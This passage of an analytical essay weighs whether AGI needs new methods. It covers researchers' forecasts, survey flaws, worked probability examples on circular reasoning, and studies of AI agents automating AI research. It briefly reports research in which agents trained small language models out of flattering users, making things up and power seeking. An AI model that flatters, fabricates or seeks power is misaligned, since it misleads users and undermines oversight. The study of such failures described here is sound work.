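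LeCun favours an alternative called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A developer hides part of a video and trains a network to predict a compact description of the missing part, so the network can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The system can then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best. LeCun's former team at Meta built a JEPA in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could guide a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects. It was made of transformers and trained by gradient descent. LeCun wants to change the training task and the way the system chooses its actions, but he would keep most of the existing methods.

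Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of experience. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say next without learning from what happens as a result. They have no goal in the world, so nothing can show that they were wrong, and they stop learning after release. Sutton wants an agent that acts, sees the consequences and keeps learning throughout its life. He suspects that language models will become another case in which a more general method beats built-in human knowledge.

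Reasoning models partly meet this objection because they try things and learn from the results, but they do so only during training. Sutton has experimental evidence that keeping a network learning is difficult. In work published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on thousands of image tasks in sequence. An earlier version of the study reported accuracy of 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. The networks had become worse at learning new tasks, in addition to forgetting old ones. The researchers largely solved the problem in their tests by continually resetting a small number of little-used units. Because this was a modest change to backpropagation, it suggests that continual learning may not need a fundamentally new method, although nobody knows whether it would work in a model the size of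 DeepSeek-V4.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, the essay that predicts a sudden leap from some future approach. He notes that people, whose brains learn from experience throughout life, invented farming, writing and science with nobody to copy. He thinks language models, by contrast, get most of their ability by imitating what people have written. A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten quotes his belief that the later stages of language model training can't be turned into "real" continual learning.

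Byrnes argues that a model can copy what an expert does at one moment without copying the process that made the person an expert. There is some evidence against this. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of other programs learning by trial and error. It then improved with practice at new tasks of the same type, even though its weights stayed fixed. The tasks were very simple, so the result shows only that imitating a learning process is possible in principle. Byrnes could still be right about learning that lasts for months.

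### Real and verbal disagreements

The next table places the six on Gleave's scale, with the methods of 2026 as the starting point. None of them used the scale, so the third column is an interpretation. Sutton first gave his estimated date in the 2010s.

| Person | What is missing | Distance from current methods | When AGI might come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Perhaps nothing | Small variant | 90% within ten years |
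| Hassabis | One or two breakthroughs | Small variant or comprehensible method | About 50% by 2030 |
| Sutskever | Generalising as well as people do | Comprehensible method | 5 to 20 years |
| LeCun | Prediction and planning in the physical world | Comprehensible method | Perhaps a decade, if all goes well |
| Sutton | Learning from experience throughout life | Comprehensible method | Even odds by 2040 |
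| Byrnes | A learning method like the brain's | Comprehensible, possibly radically different | Hard to foresee |

Some of the disagreement among these researchers is about definitions. In December 2025, LeCun said publicly that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people are highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to solve every possible problem. They could settle this by agreeing on definitions of the two terms, without changing any of their experiments.

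The term "new paradigm" causes similar confusion. Sutton and LeCun both say that language models won't lead to AGI, yet both would build on current methods, broadly defined. Most of the six would probably say that AGI will use a deep neural network, but three or four would probably say that it won't use a language model.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Amodei thinks that a system with fixed weights and a long enough memory for text might do a whole job, while Sutton and Byrnes think that it can't. Sutton and Byrnes would be wrong if a model with fixed weights spent a year in an unfamiliar job and improved as much as a good new employee. Amodei, Sutton and LeCun also disagree about whether human writing is a good foundation for AGI, so they would spend a large budget on different things.

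Nobody in the table clearly expects a radically different method, a category Gleave gave about half the probability in 2019. It may look less likely now because current methods have come so far. But the table also favours people with a research programme to describe, and someone who thinks AGI needs a theory nobody can yet imagine doesn't have one. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, goes further than most of the six by arguing that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations, but this still leaves open how different the replacement would have to be.

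The third and fourth columns show that researchers who expect to need breakthroughs don't always expect AGI later. Hassabis expects to need them and gives AGI an even chance by 2030. Gleave expected mostly incremental engineering by late 2025, but his median was still more than a decade away. The low end of Sutskever's range is 2030. Astral Codex Ten argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far off, because the timing depends on how new the paradigm has to be. The essay's list of landmark discoveries has one each in 2017, 2022 and 2024, so another of the same size in the next few years would not be unusual.

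### How far to trust these judgements

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio gives the median answers as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The forecasts moved earlier each time, so the first ones were probably too cautious. Researchers have also been cautious about particular abilities. In 2016 they expected AI to write better high-school essays than people by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing decent ones in 2022.

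LEAP's panelists seem to have made the same kind of mistake. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which left more than seven months for the record to pass their prediction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts had since changed their views substantially and now thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027.

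The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts more than developments in AI do. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 for machines that can do every task, but 2098 for machines that can take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found an even larger gap in 2023. There is no reason to expect researchers to answer questions about "current approaches" or a "fundamental breakthrough" more consistently than questions about dates.

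Survey organisers can add errors of their own. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A forecaster can be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and still give that scenario a very different chance of happening. The later question about AGI avoids this problem by asking directly for a probability, though it still defines the arrival of AGI by what a majority of the panel would say.

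The six individuals have mixed records as well. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and at most companies it wasn't. He had also said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which almost no outcome could disprove. LeCun made a clearer mistake by underestimating AI. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions before the end of that year. Sutskever was right to back large neural networks early, which is a good reason to listen to him about their limits. Sutton was right about general methods, but his doubts about language models are too recent to have much of a record, and it is too early to judge Byrnes's prediction of a leap.

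The choice of respondents biases the surveys in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Because it found the addresses through papers at six leading conferences and journals, it probably under-represents people at the top companies, which now publish less. Their under-representation matters because researchers inside and outside the companies disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025)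 likewise found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' predictions.

People at the laboratories may be more confident because they have seen unpublished results. They may also have joined because they were already confident, and they work with colleagues who agree with them. The interviews aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

People on every side have financial or career reasons to believe what they say. Fortune (2025) notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and that many researchers regard them as marketing. Sutskever and LeCun run companies that need investors to believe that ideas matter more than scale. Academics can't afford to train the largest models, so their work matters more if AGI depends on new ideas. Sutton has spent his career on reinforcement learning and Byrnes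 has spent years on AI modelled on the brain, so both would lose something if language models turned out to be enough.

These interests make some statements more credible than others, though they don't show that anyone is wrong. Hassabis, who sells language models, says they may need one or two more breakthroughs, and Sutskever, who is trying to replace today's approach, says that scaling it won't stall. The two statements are compatible, and each goes against what the speaker's company would like customers or investors to think. They deserve more weight than Amodei's hope that continual learning won't be needed or LeCun's insistence that language models lead nowhere.

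## How short timelines and known methods support each other

Amodei expects AGI within a few years and thinks current methods may be enough to build it. Each belief makes the other more plausible. If AGI arrives in 2030, researchers will have had little time to invent a new method, get it working and scale it up, so they will probably have used existing ideas. If existing ideas are enough, nobody has to wait for a discovery, and AGI should come sooner. Both inferences are reasonable, but it is a mistake to use each belief as fresh evidence for the other.

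### One set of numbers, read both ways

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough for AGI. (All the figures here are invented.) The forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within six years if they are enough, but only 10% if they aren't, because somebody would have to find the missing idea first. Multiplying these out gives the probabilities of four cases.

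| | AGI within six years | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| AGI needs something new | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The chance of AGI within six years is 30%. If it arrives by then, the chance that current methods were enough is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. If it doesn't, the chance that current methods are enough is 16 ÷ 70, or 23%.

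The forecaster can therefore say, without contradiction, that current methods probably aren't enough, but that if AGI comes soon, they probably were enough. The 80% applies only if AGI arrives in time. Averaging the 80% and the 23%, weighted by the 30% chance that AGI arrives in time and the 70% chance that it doesn't, gives the original 40%.

The smaller the gap between the 60% and the 10%, the weaker the link between date and method. Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to think the gap is small. It argues that while scaling language models still works, laboratories don't need a new approach and won't risk one. If scaling stops working, the essay predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off. Suppose this raises the forecaster's 10% to 40%. AGI within six years then has a 48% chance, and its arrival in that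 time would raise the chance that current methods were enough only from 40% to 50%. AI systems that could find missing ideas quickly would weaken the link in the same way.

"A few months" seems optimistic for continual learning, since researchers have had proposals for it for decades, and having a proposal doesn't mean it will work in a large model.

The example also shows how a forecaster should update as time passes without AGI. If the chance of AGI is spread evenly over the six years, the 40% should fall to about 38% after one year and 33% after three. This adjustment considers only the absence of AGI. A real forecaster would also consider what AI had learned to do in the meantime, which would usually matter more.

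### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the forecaster mistakenly treats 80% as the chance that current methods are enough whenever AGI comes, when it was only the chance if AGI comes soon. Putting that figure back into the calculation raises the chance of AGI within six years from 30% to 50%. Because AGI now seems closer, current methods seem even more likely to be enough, and the forecaster repeats the mistake with a higher figure.

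| Round | Current methods are enough | AGI within six years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 58% |
| 3 | 99% | 60% |

Each round multiplies the odds on current methods by six, the ratio of 60% to 10%. After three rounds without any new evidence, the forecaster is almost certain about the method and has doubled their estimate of the chance of AGI.

It is easy to reason in a circle when discussing AGI timelines and methods. Someone reads a forecast of AGI by 2032 and concludes that language models must be nearly enough. Asked later why AGI is close, the same person answers that language models are nearly enough. If the forecast came from extrapolating the compute behind language models, it already depended on that assumption. The calculation from the ages of ideas can lead to the same error, since it starts from an assumed arrival date.

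The loop can also run through several people. In the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant admits that his timelines have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with some colleagues and less than ten years away after conversations with others. If many researchers form their views like this, a survey of them contains much less independent evidence than the number of respondents suggests. Some will have short timelines because their friends think current methods are enough for AGI, and those friends may think so because everyone around them expects AGI soon.

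New evidence can justify changing both beliefs at once. Suppose a language model with fixed weights did learn a new job over a year, which Sutton and Byrnes doubt it can do. The forecaster might then raise the chance that current methods are enough from 40% to 60%, which would raise the chance of AGI within six years from 30% to 40%. Because both changes come from the same observation, neither is a further reason to make the other.

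Some evidence shortens timelines without making current methods any more likely to be enough. If chips are cheaper than expected, the forecaster might raise the 60% to 80%, because laboratories could scale current methods faster. The chance of AGI within six years would then rise to 38%. The chance that current methods are enough should stay at 40%, since cheaper chips aren't evidence that scaling is enough to reach AGI.

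It isn't always obvious which number an event should change. The release of o1 in 2024 shortened the same participant's timelines, as it did for many other people. Most of them could have taken it as a sign that language models had further to go, but o1 persuaded him that the leading laboratories were willing to innovate when their existing approach ran into diminishing returns. In the example, that raises the 10%, because it makes AGI more likely to come soon even if current methods fall short. An early date is then weaker evidence that AGI will be built with known methods.

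Forecasters can avoid circular reasoning by estimating the three starting numbers separately and calculating everything else from them. The obstacles that current methods have and haven't overcome bear mainly on the 40%. Trends in compute and spending bear on the 60%, and the time that past discoveries took to produce results bears on the 10%.

### Two interviews from 2019

Forecasters seldom state all three numbers, but Rohin Shah came close in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, though he was very uncertain, and gave "a ~30% – 40% chance that it will be via essentially current techniques".

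That sentence could be giving a conditional probability, meaning that if AGI arrives by 2039, there is a 30–40% chance it was built with current techniques. Or it could be giving a joint probability, a 30–40% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and is built with current techniques. The transcript supports the second reading, because Shah restates the question as his credence in AGI "developed in two decades by current-ish techniques" before answering.

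| Reading | AGI by 2039, current techniques | AGI by 2039, other techniques | Share for current techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30–40% | 10–20% | 60–80% |
| Conditional | 15–20% | 30–35% | 30–40% |

On the joint reading of the summary, Shah thought current techniques were the likely route if AGI came within twenty years, but on the conditional reading he thought they probably weren't. Someone who had only the summary could cite him in support of either view.

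Even the 50% is less clear than it looks in the summary. Shah first said that AGI would come "via essentially current techniques", then that two decades seemed plausible, "maybe 50% or something". He may have meant the chance of AGI by any method or only by current techniques. If he meant the second, his 30–40% was a more cautious answer to the same question, and dividing one number by the other gives nothing useful. The most natural reading is that the 30–40% is a joint probability and the 50% is the chance of AGI by any method, but an offhand interview remark can't support much precision.

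Shah defined current techniques fairly broadly, as deep learning, perhaps with reinforcement learning or with training that teaches a system how to learn, as long as something like backpropagation was still involved. He wanted to exclude only a future in which the field had, in hindsight, completely reversed direction. His definition is wider than Gleave's small variants but narrower than Gleave's comprehensible methods, which might not use gradient descent at all.

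He reasoned that a system trained on a huge variety of tasks, with enough compute, would come to use much the same concepts as people do. He also thought that because gradient descent is a slow and crude way to learn, it would eventually produce a system with a better learning procedure of its own, much as evolution produced people who can learn. GPT-3 appeared the following year and fits this description quite well, since it learned new tasks from examples in its prompt.

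The interviewer, Asya Bergal, then pointed out that his account assumed enough growth in computing power. Shah agreed that he had no good reason to believe in that growth and said that perhaps he should lower his figures a bit. His response shows how one assumption can support both beliefs. Suppose he starts with a midpoint of 35% for current techniques and 15% for everything else, and the doubt about compute cuts the 35% to 25%. The probability of AGI by 2039 then falls from 50% to 40%, and the share of it that comes from current techniques falls from 70% to 63%. A critic who presented the longer timeline and the lower share as separate objections would be counting Bergal's point twice.

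Shah also said that the Median Group would agree with some of his analysis but conclude that AGI is extremely far away, because evolution used an amount of computation that nobody could match. Known methods can be enough in principle and still need more computation than anyone can afford for a century. The second inference, from known methods to an early date, therefore depends on an estimate of how much computation those methods will require.

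A week later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Bergal asked Christiano to imagine learning that AGI would not be prosaic AGI, his term for AGI built by extending current methods. Christiano said his timelines would shift a lot. He had no strong view on whether they would get shorter or longer, and said that would depend on exactly what he had learned.

In the worked example, learning that current methods are not enough lowers the chance of AGI within six years from 30% to 10%. Bergal's question was slightly different. Current methods might not be the route to AGI because they don't work, or because somebody finds a faster route first. In the first case AGI would probably come later, but in the second it could be closer than we would expect from trends in compute. Christiano didn't spell this out, but it is a good reason for his uncertainty. "Current methods would be enough"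 and "AGI will be built with current methods" are different claims, and the difference grows the longer AGI takes.

### A likely case and a useful one

Christiano argued in November 2016 that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. His argument required only a reasonable chance that current methods would lead to AGI, though people sometimes take it as a forecast that they will. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and said there were no convincing arguments against it. He added that someone in 1990 who was made to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given 10–20% to the same group of methods.

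The rest of the case was that alignment researchers would gain little by waiting for AGI. If AGI comes from known methods, building it will, by definition, reveal no deep new principle of intelligence, so researchers who can't align it today would get little help from having it in front of them. Christiano thought they might work several times faster with it but would still lack the basic idea. Meanwhile, they can start on systems that already exist.

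He answered the worry that details still matter with a simple bound. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some design choice that nobody has made yet. Researchers can bet on the likeliest option, so knowing the choice in advance would speed up their work by at most

1 ÷ (probability of the likeliest option)

If the most likely option has a 25% chance, early work is worth at least a quarter as much as work done with full knowledge. This holds only when people can list the options, so it doesn't apply to a method that nobody has imagined.

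Christiano also thought that whatever AGI people build will probably share techniques with prosaic AGI. In 2019 he again said that learning would probably play a part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did too. He accepted that his own solution might be useless if AGI came by another route. He called prosaic AI close to the worst possible case for alignment, because developers would build it by so much trial and error. That gives researchers a reason to prepare for it even if they think another route is more likely.

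His last reason depends directly on the link between dates and methods. Work on alignment matters more if AGI comes soon, since there will be less time and fewer people to do it later, and if AGI comes soon it is more likely to be prosaic. Christiano guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it was otherwise. Applied to the four cases in the first table, with six years as the dividing line, a weight of 10 for the early cases gives

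current methods: 24 × 10 + 16 = 256

something new: 6 × 10 + 54 = 114

Current methods get 256 of the 370 points, or 69%. A forecaster can sensibly devote most of a research budget to current methods even while thinking they are probably not enough. The 69% measures where work would do the most good and is not a probability. Similarly, the fact that a field is full of people studying language models is not a sign that language models will lead to AGI.

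Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to preparing this way because they thought that prosaic AGI probably couldn't be aligned and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano replied that it is hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every method anyone might try. If prosaic AGI could not be aligned, that would be vital to know, since laboratories could not hope to catch up on safety after building it and would have to agree in advance not to build it.

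Google DeepMind makes a similar choice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its plan assumes that the leading systems will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, but treats the timeline as unclear. A laboratory can assume the current paradigm without expecting AGI soon, because it needs a specific kind of system to prepare for. The plan also assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, as long as compute and research effort grow steadily. An unexpected new method could break both the assumption about the paradigm and the assumption about steady progress, so the two aren't independent.

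### Known methods and a late date

MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked a different combination of beliefs in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main target was Cotra's biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra based her compute estimates on methods like today's, and her median date was 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Yudkowsky objected that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, on knowledge of how to build AI, and on how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to plot on a graph. The second also grows, but nobody can measure it well, and he thought people knew almost nothing about the third. Over thirty years, he argued, researchers looking for ways to reach their goals with less computing power would find some. So if AGI came in 2040, it would come "via some route that you don't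 know how to take". If it came in 2025, researchers might already know the route, but then a forecast centred on 2050 would be wrong anyway.

The first inference also works in reverse. A late date leaves plenty of time for new methods, so the least plausible forecast is that AGI takes decades and is still built with today's methods. This is the 16% case in the worked example, and even then a better method might produce AGI first. Yudkowsky thought deep learning could still be the leading method when AGI arrived only if AGI arrived early.

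Yudkowsky was right that a smooth average can hide a change of method. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. By that rule, Yudkowsky said, the methods of 2017 without the transformer should have matched GPT-2 in 2019 with only about twice the compute. But Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer, even at a very small scale.

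Yudkowsky's other historical argument is weaker. He used Hans Moravec, a roboticist who compared computers with brains in a 1988 book, as an example of the same mistake. Yudkowsky said Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, and was almost exactly right about the hardware but wrong about AI. Commenters who checked the book found that Moravec had expected a supercomputer with the power of a brain by 2010, but had written of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, so that forecast hasn't failed yet.

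Several people defended compute-based forecasts. Carl Shulman commented that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasts should be based mainly on compute. Another commenter compared the chess program that won the 1995 computer world championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. But chess is a favorable example for this argument, because the old programs kept improving on faster machines. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

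Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had never assumed AGI would come from deep learning. She had estimated when one route would become affordable, and by then somebody might have found a cheaper one. On this view, 2052 is a rough upper limit for the median. Cotra had written that her probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, when a shortage of data or something else might hold AI back, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found a different route. Karnofsky also thought it was overconfident to expect a new paradigm by 2040. Deep learning had led the field for almost a decade, and the more frequent changes before 2012 came when AI was making less progress.

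Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about an upper limit. It holds only if the expensive route works, and he suspected that it didn't. He expected the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has run that test, because developers changed the design and added reinforcement learning. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, thanks to additions that he would have counted as deep learning. One was the mixture of experts, which DeepSeek-V4 uses in every layer. Yudkowsky had given it as an example of a possible improvement, though he doubted that it would lead anywhere. He had also said that even a modest change like this could ruin Cotra's calculation if it saved enough compute.

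Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from 2026, finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well but underestimated algorithmic progress. She put it at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure for the following years was 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other. Because of this and a smaller error about compute, she predicted that the effective compute behind AI would grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times a year. With Epoch AI's figures, a later version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

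The same essay finds no sign so far of the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind, and argues that reasoning models were not a big enough change to count. It still credits him with a good argument for expecting AGI before 2050, which is that either deep learning would pay off early or people would have time to find something better. Astral Codex Ten concludes that deep learning did pay off early, but this is premature while AGI doesn't exist. The argument also omits a third possibility, that current methods fall short and their replacement takes decades to find. That possibility accounts for most of the 54% in the worked example.

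## Whether AI systems could find the missing ideas

Even if AGI needs new ideas, it might arrive soon if AI systems, rather than people, could find them. In the worked example above, the forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within six years if current methods fall short. Suppose the possibility that AI systems find the missing ideas raises that figure to 30% and changes nothing else. The overall chance of AGI within six years then rises from 30% to 42%. If AGI does arrive by then, the chance that current methods were enough is 24 ÷ 42, or 57%, down from 80%.

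| Chance of AGI within six years if current methods fall short | Overall chance within six years | Chance that current methods were enough, if AGI arrives by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 30% | 42% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, needing a new idea causes no delay at all, so an early arrival reveals nothing about the method.

If current methods fall short, raising the chance of meeting the six-year deadline from 10% to 30% is a large step. People working without AI inventors would miss the deadline in 90% of these cases. AI systems would have to find the missing idea in about 22% of that 90%, early enough for developers to build AGI with it in time (10% + 90% × 22% ≈ 30%).

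The AI systems doing the searching would also have the weaknesses that made a new idea necessary. If Sutskever is right that models generalise badly, they will probably struggle with research unlike anything in their training. They might succeed anyway, as evolution, which cannot reason, produced people who can. But a model that proved good at invention would suggest that current methods go further than the forecaster thought, which should raise the 40% chance that they are enough. If that rose to 50%, the chance of AGI within six years would be 45%, and the share due to current methods would be back to 67%.

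### Engineering

AI agents can already do most of the engineering in a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for chips. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The team had to fix one bug in the agents' software. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

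The companies' own figures suggest the same, though outsiders can't check them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, which would have required it to identify the problem too. The 26% figure doesn't show how many of the ideas came from Claude.

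The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced.

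### Choosing experiments

The researchers whose questions Kirgis and colleagues had borrowed graded the agents' two papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents were much worse at testing ideas than at coming up with them. Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own first approaches, and one of the papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality.

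One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The agent set aside 42 hours to explore several methods but settled on one after 5 hours. The other question was how to detect when the data fed to a model differs from what the model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would help. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

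Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which spotted many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. An agent that drops its most ambitious idea after one small test fails will miss any method that needs adjustment or a larger scale before it works.

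Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own answers. They had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had six days. Stronger models have appeared since.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports better results on a narrower kind of choice, the next step in a research session. It compared suggestions from Anthropic's models with what the human researcher had chosen. According to a summary by gentic.news, the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The summary adds that people were still better at deciding which problems matter and at recognising a dead end. Those decisions went wrong in the two rejected papers.

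Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is on open questions like these, and how much is on improving a score that somebody has already defined. If most of it is the second kind, AI could speed up progress a great deal even if its judgement didn't improve.

### Conceiving a method

Agents do far better when they have a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as flattering the user or making things up. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's scores and code. An agent would read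 the literature, propose a method, train a model with it for about half an hour on one chip and send the result to a separate evaluator. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the ten problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions were uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

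Most of the winning methods came from existing research. To reduce flattery, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which extends a published approach. For power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training on preferences. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI model rated as sufficiently novel, the winning methods' novelty rose from about 40 to about 65 out of 100, well above the human ideas. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. So agents can produce unusual ideas when asked, but those ideas are useful only if someone can tell which ones work.

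Developers have adopted some methods that automated searches found:

- In 2017 Google researchers used a program to search through thousands of possible formulas for the units of a neural network. The winner, Swish, is now part of SwiGLU, one of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Other researchers had already proposed the same formula by hand.
- In 2023 another Google team evolved small programs until they found Lion, an optimizer that needs less memory than Adam. Google used it in its search advertising system.
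- In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to code and an automatic test keeps the best ones. Google said that it had sped up one operation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

In each case, people chose the part to improve and supplied a quick test of success. On Gleave's scale, all three results are small variants. People came up with all eleven ideas in the table of DeepSeek-V4's components, including the ones from 2022 and 2024.

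A laboratory could be using a more important invention made by AI without saying so, but there is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't as of October 2026. The research group METR had just spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

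For the worked example, this evidence supports a figure above 10% if the missing idea is a new combination of known parts and a short experiment can reveal its value. DeepSeek's reasoning recipe was roughly of this kind. If AGI needs a method as different from today's as gradient descent is from logic programming, little evidence yet supports raising the 10%. The forecaster would have to rely on the trend of quick improvement in models.

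### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which could speed up research further. METR's November report is the most detailed outside look at this loop so far. Its main finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AI was mostly helping human researchers, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

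Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight. In a review that May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Even accurate answers could fit with a mere doubling overall. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The time needed falls to

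0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was, so research goes twice as fast. If AI did the 55% instantly, research would still go only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this happening inside Anthropic, where people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

There are several reasons to doubt even the doubling. METR acknowledged that the underlying index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi, who thinks the acceleration is real, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic removed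 from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would have helped other developers go faster. METR's own team also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

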